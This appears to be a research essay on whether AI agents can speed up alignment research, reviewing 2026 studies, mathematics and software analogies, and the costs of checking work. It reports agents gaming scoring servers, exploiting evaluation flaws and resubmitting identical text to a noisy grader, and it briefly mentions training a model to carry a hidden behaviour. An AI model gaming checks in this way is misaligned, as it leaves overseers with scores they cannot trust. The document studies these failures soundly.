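The model of random draws also assumes that each project is self-contained. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, objects that progress on the hardest problems doesn't divide into self-contained projects. He thinks a team of skilled alignment researchers four times as large would still need far more than a quarter of the time. The researchers with the most original ideas each pursue their own direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's founders, didn't speed up each other's work, and newcomers with their own visions didn't speed up either of them. Assistants might make one of these researchers twice as fast, but Soares has tried and failed to get several leaders to work in the same direction.

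Soares illustrates the worry with a deliberately crude model in which every vision would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. A thousand visionaries would then take as long as one. Soares accepts that real paths differ in length and that extra people help a little. But some workable paths may be visible only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of an earlier generation, which would make the wait harder to avoid.

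The best reply is that nobody knows which paths work or how long they are. Most may lead nowhere and a few may succeed quickly, so exploring more of them improves the chance of finding a short one. Suppose each path takes 30 years on average, but has the same chance of succeeding each month, however long someone has already worked on it. If ten researchers work on separate paths, the first success comes after three years on average, the same as if they could divide a single path perfectly among themselves.

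This reply goes too far in the other direction, because it implies that 20 years of sustained thought bring a researcher no closer to success. More realistically, a researcher might need ten years of groundwork, followed by an uncertain wait that averages 20 years. Adding researchers would shorten only the wait, so ten of them would reach the first success after about 12 years on average, and a hundred after just over ten.

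Agents might shorten the groundwork. Thirty years at 2,000 hours a year is 60,000 hours of work, which an agent running around the clock at human speed would finish in just under seven years. At ten times human speed it would take about eight months, although experiments that take a fixed time would slow it down. But an agent, or a series of agents that build on each other's notes, would have to pursue one line of thought and learn from its failures. Producing four unrelated papers every half hour wouldn't shorten the groundwork, however long it continued.

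## What have automated alignment researchers achieved so far?

In two 2026 studies, Anthropic gave teams of AI agents an alignment problem and let them try one solution after another. In both, the agents' best method beat human researchers' best, although the humans had far less opportunity to experiment. A computer could easily score solutions to both problems, and agents have done much worse on research without such a score.

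### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues studied a small version of the problem of supervising AI systems smarter than people. A weak model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) labeled examples, and a stronger model with four billion parameters learned from those labels, including the mistakes. In the main task, the stronger model learned to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

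The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. If the student trains on the teacher's labels instead and reaches 65%, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so the PGR is 0.25.

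Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days. They proposed ideas, trained models, sent predictions to a scoring server, and shared their findings and code. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. In the example above, that would take the student to 79.4%.

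The comparison is lopsided because the two people had about 110 working hours between them, assuming eight-hour days, and were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. Still, a laboratory can buy 800 hours of agent work much more easily than it can hire people for the same number of hours.

Some of the agents' methods are surprisingly simple. One trains the student first on the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on the full set. This method alone gave a PGR of 0.68, almost three times the human result. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

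A method that does best on one dataset may depend on that dataset's quirks, so the researchers also tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, adjusting the settings but not the design. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking computer code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses from before training, which are much less accurate for code.

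These results are better evidence than the 0.97 on the main task. The agents could submit to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were effectively using that task's test data to guide their search. They also sometimes gamed the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

The researchers then took one method, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they measured Sonnet's initial judgements too crudely for the method to work. One failed attempt is weak evidence about whether the agents' other methods would work on large models, but the study provides no evidence that they would.

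### Ten measurable failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave agents ten faults to reduce, all of which public benchmarks can measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a disguised harmful request succeeds
- prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in its data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
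- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and wrote up a method. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

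For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined the results with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score when progress is uneven and makes it zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is only 32%.

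Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up under Petri, an automated auditor that generates conversations to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

This success depended on having several benchmarks to optimise. The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes a team that tried to reduce prompt injection using only one benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model 12% worse on a third.

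The fixes may also have made the models less useful. Anthropic says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A drop counted as damage only if it was statistically significant, which with 200 questions meant more than about 11 to 13 points. According to the full paper, this check can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged.

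Chen and colleagues also gave twelve agents a week to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve a week to do the same in a 72-billion-parameter model. The average score on Petri's 1-to-10 scale, where lower is safer, fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger one. Some submissions did much better, but nearly all of them made the model refuse more harmless requests, so the researchers rejected them.

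In the experiment closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closes 72%. However, the 65% is Sonnet 5's best result on the audit whose score it was trying to raise, and that audit covers only ten faults. A released model has to behave well in many situations the audit doesn't cover.

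### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power for experiments, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

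The researchers wrote down their ideas for someone else to implement, though, and never saw the results. Agents could test a method, see that it had failed on one benchmark, and fix it. This matters a lot because the scoring rule gives zero to any method with one weak result. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's capabilities. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

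The size of the agents' lead on deception depends on which results are compared. Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans closing 20%, but the agents' figure is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the humans' is the average of all the proposals from six people. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both methods were based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without any. The difference might have been smaller still if the person behind the human version had had two days to improve it.

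The 30 teams of agents that each started from one human-written idea performed about as well as the 30 teams that chose their own direction. Teams given an idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. Human ideas may still have helped, since all 60 teams first read a survey of the published literature. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 29% of the gap when given such a survey and 21% when not. The researchers tried each condition only once, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

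### How much of the best score is luck?

The agents' top score on each fault was the best of about 150 noisy measurements, and Chen and colleagues warn that this makes it too high. If all 150 methods really closed 50% of the gap, but each measurement had random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would appear to close about 58%. People submitted only about four ideas per fault, and if those were equally good, luck would raise their best score by about 3 points.

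In reality, some methods are better than others, so a high score is partly deserved. Let τ be the standard deviation of the methods' true quality and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If both follow a normal distribution, the best of n methods will appear to beat the average by:

m(n) × √(τ² + σ²)

Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, as before. Only a share of this lead is real:

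τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ is 4 points and σ is 3, the best of 150 methods appears to be 13.2 points above average, but only 8.5 of those points are real. The best of 10,000 methods appears to be 19.3 points above average, of which 12.3 are real. Testing more methods still finds a better one, but it also increases the exaggeration from 4.8 points to 6.9.

Retesting the winner on fresh data removes the exaggeration, because the winner wasn't chosen for its score on that data. The unseen benchmarks and the Petri audits were retests of this kind, so luck can't easily explain why the methods work at all, though it could explain part of their lead over the human ideas.

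The full paper also includes a small experiment on how much the search gained by finding the best method. For two faults, the researchers ranked the methods that had improved every benchmark without clearly damaging capability, then audited four from different points in the ranking. Lower Petri scores indicate safer behavior.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
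| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A middling method provided nearly all the safety improvement. For deception, the winning method was no better than the middling one, and for prompt injection it was only 0.4 points better. If this pattern is common, most of the agents' work improved a score without making the model much safer. But four methods for each of two faults are weak evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that the small models may already have been about as safe as they could become, or the benefits may still be growing too slowly for this experiment to detect.

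Both week-long runs also stopped improving before they ended. The 32-billion-parameter model had its best result with 41 submissions to go, and the larger model with 112 to go. Ideas may have been running out, but this could also be chance. If the larger model's 227 submissions had been independent draws of the same average quality, there would have been about a 50% chance that the best one came in the first 115.

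### Agents tend to have the same ideas

The expected benefit of a large search shrinks when the attempts resemble each other, and both studies found that agents' ideas are rather similar. Wen and colleagues sorted ideas into eleven families, such as filtering the data or combining several models. When all nine agents got the same instructions, they quickly settled on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. These agents still reached a PGR of a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline.

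The agents that reached 0.97 had each received a different, deliberately vague starting point. One suggestion was to use interpretability tools, for example, and another was to change how much weight each training example received. More detailed instructions were less useful. In early trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but these also clustered around self-training, and many that sounded sensible didn't work.

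Chen and colleagues found just as much narrowing, but it didn't seem to hurt the scores. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Across the ten faults, the variety of methods stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while the scores kept rising.

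They also tried to create variety on the jailbreak task by giving each of five agents a different human idea. At first, the agents' methods were as varied as an even spread across 3.7 families, compared with 2.8 for teams whose members all started from one human idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, variety in every team had fallen to the equivalent of 1.3 families, and the teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead.

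The two studies conflict less than they seem to about whether variety helps. In the jailbreak experiment, starting with five different ideas didn't help, but the agents soon dropped them, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the variety lasted. The problems also differed. Published methods recovered less than a quarter of the gap in the first study, so agents had good reason to look elsewhere. For sycophancy, the literature already contained a workable approach that agents could refine to make progress. Wen and colleagues also ran only one team with varied starting points and one without, so chance may account for some of the difference between the two teams.

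To make agents more original, Chen and colleagues reran two searches and let the agents test an idea only if a language model found it sufficiently surprising. The new winner for power seeking was much safer than the old one in the Petri audit, but the new winner for sycophancy was less safe.

Starting the whole search again may not produce new ideas either. The research group Arcadia Impact describes three of its own projects in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, and reports that repeat runs arrived at the same strategies and failures. In one project, agents had to collect evidence that Claude was influencing the opinions of AI safety researchers. Two separate runs, using different Claude models, calculated what share of a popular testing framework's code changes Claude had written and made this their main evidence, although nobody had suggested it.

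### Can volume make up for missing taste?

Anthropic infers from the first study that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of" research taste. If experiments are cheap, agents could stumble on what an experienced researcher would have foreseen, and might succeed in directions that such a researcher would have abandoned. Wen and colleagues go a little further, arguing that if you judge taste only by results, it is unclear whether a search needs taste or just variety.

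Agents succeeded with ideas that the researchers had expected to fail, and a simple method could outperform an elegant statistical one, so experienced people's judgement about what would work was not very reliable on this problem. In the second study, agents gained no advantage from starting with an experienced researcher's idea. If taste mainly consists of choosing a good starting point, 150 quick experiments seem to have been an adequate replacement for it.

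But neither study tested the effect of volume alone. The clearest comparison is between two teams of nine agents. One team got much further because people had assigned its members different research directions, which is evidence that variety helps. Nobody has shown that ninety agents with identical instructions would have done as well as that team.

The agents also used feedback to guide their search. Wen and colleagues considered using a simple program instead, which would keep the highest-scoring ideas and alter them at random. They argue that it would often abandon a good idea because of a fixable bug, whereas an agent can read the training records, find the problem and try again. Chen and colleagues found that agents closed 23% of the gap on sycophancy when they could read each other's results and 17% when they couldn't, although the researchers ran each version only once. Feedback may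 account for much of the apparent effect of volume.

People also used a lot of research taste before the agents started. Wen and colleagues picked an important problem, found a way to measure progress on it as a single number, and chose models that could be trained in under two hours but still had a large gap between them. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 answers from every benchmark and selected models with plenty of room to improve. Anthropic itself calls the first problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. The second study had to combine several measures, but other researchers had already built tests for the faults it used.

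Short trials were just as important. At 30 minutes each, 150 training runs take 75 hours on one chip. If a fault shows up only after an AI agent has worked for a week, 150 tests in a row would take almost three years. Chen and colleagues expect this to slow work on harder failures, and suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, which would be a form of taste. Running many experiments can probably replace taste when a mistake wastes only half an hour, but good judgement about what to try becomes more valuable as each attempt takes longer.

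### Research without an easy score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that had no score to optimise. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used, and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

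The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the human authors. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They spent less than half their model-use budget, so a bigger budget would hardly have helped.

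Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had their own views on how to answer the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of the same problems appeared. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

Agents have also struggled with interpretability, which is closer to the centre of alignment research. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of models and tools on 20 tasks that involved finding features inside a model that correspond to particular concepts. The best agents came close to an expert at finding features that respond to the right concept and not to similar ones, but were far behind at using those features to change what the model writes. They often designed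 a reasonable experiment and then misread the measurements.

Arcadia Impact's least successful project was on Claude's influence, and agents had to write a persuasive blog post for it. A language model scored each draft because there was no objective measure. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher one. The top score rose without any improvement in the post, which is a clear example of the best-of-many problem.

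However, the group's most successful project also lacked a useful score, though by accident. Its agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests and used these to develop a better method. When Arcadia Impact reran the project, the new agents did much the same. Agents therefore don't always need to be given an easily calculated score, at least when they can build a sensible one themselves.

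Outside Anthropic, there is more evidence that laboratories use agents heavily than that the agents make alignment discoveries. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But only a tiny share of the agent work was high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

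*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026), a study from Meta, gives the clearest sign of where people still make a difference. The researchers asked an agent to build a difficult benchmark for AI research agents. Without human direction, the agent produced one on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, which made it almost useless for measuring progress. With one sentence of direction from a person, the agent built a benchmark on judging whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, and Opus 5 scored 83. With detailed instructions and a hand-picked set of sources, its score fell to 66. On a second topic, avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the detailed instructions lowered the score only from 91 to 84.

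The comparison is rough because the unaided result comes from a single run with ten tasks, on a topic the agent chose itself. The sources may also have helped as much as the instructions. Still, detailed human guidance seems to have been valuable for Meta's agent, while it made no difference to Chen and colleagues' agents. The most likely reason is that their agents started with benchmarks that people had already chosen and checked, whereas Meta's agent had to decide what was worth measuring.

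## Is the bottleneck producing results or checking them?

Researchers disagree about what is holding alignment research back. If too few people do it, agents that cost $22 an hour or less should speed it up enormously. If the main difficulty is telling good work from bad, the agents may mostly add to the papers that nobody has checked. Work has already become easy to produce in mathematics, laboratory science and software, and the experience of those fields gives some idea of what to expect.

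### What is holding alignment research back?

The case for automating alignment research usually starts from a shortage of researchers. Wen and colleagues write that the field has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". If agents took over the well-specified problems, people could spend more time on the vaguer and riskier ones, where human judgement matters most.

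However, the same study suggests that the bottleneck is already shifting. Once agents can propose and test ideas, Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be designing evaluations on which agents can make progress without exploiting flaws in the evaluation. This was difficult even on a problem with a clear numerical score. On a maths-checking task, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. On the coding task, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be right. They also found correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and no practical limit on submissions stopped them.

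David Africa puts the bottleneck earlier, in deciding exactly what to ask. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides alignment research into four categories:

- **A:** carrying out a clear specification, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model
- **B:** open-ended technical work within one field, such as designing a new test for sycophancy
- **C:** turning a vague concern into a precise question, such as defining deception well enough to be confident that a test measures it
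- **D:** strategic judgement, such as weighing different kinds of evidence to decide how far to trust a model

Africa expects AI to automate a task sooner if people can easily check the output, the task is well specified, feedback arrives quickly, there is plenty of training data, and the work doesn't combine many fields. In March 2026, Africa forecast that work in category A would be almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months. In category C, Africa expected AI to at most about double people's productivity within 18 months. An agent can suggest twenty ways to make a concern precise, but someone still has to decide which one captures it.

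Three of the five research agendas that Africa discusses had not found the right precise questions. Africa also describes a debate project at Google DeepMind that moved slowly even though it had a very strong team with access to automation. One unexpected problem was that the debate juries were too alike. Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for people to carry out experiments and instead back researchers who are good at choosing directions. Africa admits that the evidence for this is limited, since nobody seems to have a good benchmark for turning vague concerns into precise questions.

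The newsletter Import AI (2026) goes further, claiming that the only meaningful thing a person did in Wen and colleagues' study was choose the research directions. But people also chose the problem and built the tests, and agents would have to take over that work too.

### Automating the easily checked work first

Carlsmith considers evaluation the more fundamental problem. If developers can tell whether an AI system has done a task well, they can train it on that judgement, or keep changing things until the results improve. If they can't, the system may learn to exploit mistakes in the grading or tell people what they want to hear. It may also produce work that nobody knows how to judge.

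Carlsmith thinks people judge experiments much more reliably than conceptual arguments. He therefore proposes automating experimental alignment research first and using it to help automate conceptual research.

If agents can already run good experiments, a developer could have them test thousands of variations on debate and other methods for helping people judge arguments they can't follow unaided. The agents could also study models' internals and how models behave when nobody can check their answers. If one of the models they studied later wrote a strategy paper that nobody could test, people would at least have evidence about how reliable its work tends to be. Similarly, someone who can't follow string theory can learn something about a textbook's reliability from who wrote it and how.

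The plan depends on trust carrying over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Experiments on this are hardest in fields such as philosophy, which most resemble conceptual alignment research, because they have no agreed set of right answers. A model hiding its goals could also behave well in the experiments. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems but is cautiously optimistic that experimental work can do most of what is needed to build an automated researcher as good as the top human experts.

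Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that companies face the same problem elsewhere. A company that wants AI to write business strategies or design cancer treatments has to judge work that can't easily be scored, so it has a commercial reason to find better methods. But those methods may arrive too late for alignment, and a mistake there could do far more damage than a failed business strategy.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that institutional capacity is the main constraint on alignment research. It criticises the idea that the research is limited mainly by AI's abilities and will therefore speed up as the risks grow. Some forecasters infer from this idea that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. An example of weak institutional capacity would be a company where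 agents invent an excellent monitor but nobody has the authority to delay a release until engineers install it. Carlsmith has a related worry that a company might build a capable automated researcher and then give it too little time, staff or computing power.

These diagnoses lead to different predictions about what happens when research becomes easier to produce. If researchers' time is the main constraint, progress should rise roughly in step with output. If checking is the main constraint, unchecked work should pile up. If Africa is right, progress will come mostly on questions that someone has already made precise. If institutions are the problem, good results will often go unused.

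### What happened when mathematics became cheap

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on 372, or about 9%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

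*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, and the paper very roughly estimates the cost of each at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, the 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million in total, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem that OpenAI counts as completely solved. At that price, a 9% success rate is not a serious drawback, as long as someone can identify the successes.

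A computer could do much of the checking for many of these papers. About 45% came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One is a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean version of its main statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library. A mathematician can read those nine lines and let the computer check the proof.

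The papers without Lean code were less secure. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day after releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it covers only errors that people found almost immediately.

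Errors can also spread when papers build on each other. The release includes a 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had yet confirmed. One more mistake could therefore invalidate several results.

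Even with Lean, someone has to check that the computer has proved the right thing. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks correct but is false, because Lean includes zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. But if a mistake made a statement too easy instead of false, Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

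Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not said that it did. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. A reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that the code covers the whole paper.

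Some statements take far more than nine lines. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take up around 5,600 lines of code, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult ones. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the writer's own computer ran out of memory trying to compile it, so Anthropic had to lend the writer a machine with 96 processor cores.

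AI is making this kind of checking easier as well. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own results. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a poor job would probably do lasting damage.

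Mathematicians can also know that a proof is correct without being able to use it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the papers, but only once they understand them. The alternative is to leave the understanding to AI as well. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

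The release shows that researchers' time was a constraint in mathematics, since cheap AI labour solved problems that had been open for decades. It also fits Africa's view, because mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely. Africa's March forecast did worse. It tentatively had the automation of well-defined mathematics lagging 6 to 12 months behind experimental machine learning, but OpenAI's release came only seven months after that forecast.

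### Untested hypotheses and unreleased software

Few other sciences have anything like Lean. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

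A growing backlog isn't necessarily a bad sign. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and AI increases the number its scientists think of from twelve to a hundred. The laboratory will still test ten, but those ten will probably be better than before if the scientists can tell roughly which hypotheses are most promising. If they can't, the extra 88 are almost worthless.

Software shows a similar gap between activity and finished work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match the extra activity either.

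A large gap is what you would expect if writing code is only part of the work. Suppose AI makes a share f of a project s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the whole project then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, coding would have been about 36% of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then increase releases by only about 56%. This is rough because the 2.8 figure is the top of a range and some of the extra code may never have been meant for release. But the same reasoning applies to an alignment team whose agents run experiments instantly while people take just as long as before to interpret them.

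*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

This is evidence that more output doesn't have to mean worse output, but it has limits. Developers told to double their output might split one change into two. And if the share of mistakes stays at 2%, going from 1,000 changes to 2,000 raises the number of mistakes from 20 to 40. Programmers also tend to discover bad code when a test fails or a customer complains, whereas a mistaken conclusion about whether a model is hiding its goals might not cause visible trouble until much later.

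### Bug reports nobody could trust

The team that maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported real security flaws. AI made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that did not exist, but checking them still took a lot of work because someone on the team had to investigate each one.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20% of the year's security reports were AI slop and that only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for anywhere from half an hour to a few hours. Even at three people and half an hour each, the team would spend 30 hours of work for each real vulnerability. The people sending false reports spent almost no effort on them and might have earned a reward.

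Stenberg stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. By April, Stenberg described less slop but a flood of reports, many of them really good, that took hours every day to handle. Better models and the end of the rewards probably both improved the reports, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. A true report also takes longer to deal with than an obviously false one, because someone has to fix the flaw.

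AI had been useful to curl before then. In autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to compile a long list of possible problems, which led the team to fix dozens of real bugs. Unlike many people sending slop, Rogers was an expert who could filter what the tools produced.

### How the cost of checking changes the sums

These cases suggest that volume helps when checking is cheap. To see why, suppose that each paper costs g to produce and c to check, and that a share p of the papers are good. If the check always gives the right answer, the cost of finding one good paper is:

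(g + c) / p

Suppose a paper by people costs $10,000 to produce and one in five is good, while a paper by agents costs $100 and one in fifty is good. Whether agents are the cheaper source of good papers depends on how much it costs to check each paper.

| Cost of checking one paper | Cost per good paper, people | Cost per good paper, agents |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50,500 | $10,000 |
| $1,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
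| $5,000 | $75,000 | $255,000 |

When checking a paper costs $5,000, making the agents cheaper barely helps. Even if their papers cost nothing to produce, each good one would cost $250,000 to find. Halving the cost of checking would reduce the total per good paper to $130,000, and doubling the share of good papers would reduce it to $127,500. A quick screen that rejected most of the bad papers would also help, because only the remaining papers would need the full $5,000 check.

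Lean puts some of mathematics in the top row of the table. At curl, reports took almost no effort to produce, but the team had to spend time checking them, and most were worthless. The company that He and colleagues studied seems to have kept checking manageable even with twice as many changes, so a flood won't inevitably overwhelm reviewers. The sums also leave out the harm from bad papers that pass the check. That harm matters much more when a paper informs a release decision than when it addresses an unsolved problem in algebra.

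### Which parts of alignment resemble mathematics?

Some alignment research is mathematics, such as proofs about which side a debate favours. Lean can check those proofs, but someone still has to decide whether a theorem's definition of honesty is right. In the Fermat example, the mistake was a zero that shouldn't have been there, and any mathematician who knew Lean could spot it. Definitions of "honest" or "deceptive" are much harder to check because experts don't agree on what they should include. An agent could prove 500 theorems about a badly chosen definition, and they would all be useless even though the proofs were correct.

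Choosing that definition belongs to Africa's category C. Africa mentions a related argument that theoretical computer science will be harder to automate than experiments on AI models. Experimenters can partly make up for a lack of intuition by trying many things, but a theorist has to decide what to leave out of a formal model, and it is hard to check whether something important was left out. Making proofs easier to produce would therefore help alignment most where people already agree on what they want to prove.

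As in mathematics, a computer can score each attempt to reduce a measurable fault such as sycophancy, and Anthropic's agents did well on problems of this kind. But a benchmark, unlike a proof, becomes less useful over time. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* notes that more capable models find the same tasks easier, so researchers have to select new questions to suit each model. Some of the work of checking therefore has to be redone every time a developer builds a better model.

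The agents' methods may also become harder to understand. Wen and colleagues verified their agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to devise them. They expect verification to take longer if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to make their work easier to follow.

Reports of misbehaviour are more like curl's bug reports. If an agent finds that a model sabotages code, it can supply the prompts and settings, and someone else can run the test again. Checking is easy if the behaviour appears every time, but much harder if it appears once in 10,000 attempts or if people disagree about whether it was sabotage or a clumsy mistake.

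Experiments on how models learn, or on what happens inside them, are closer to laboratory science. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can copy a model exactly and repeat an experiment overnight. A backlog of untested hypotheses should therefore shrink faster than it would in biology, if the experiments are cheap. Agents can run the extra experiments themselves, but someone still has to decide what the results mean.

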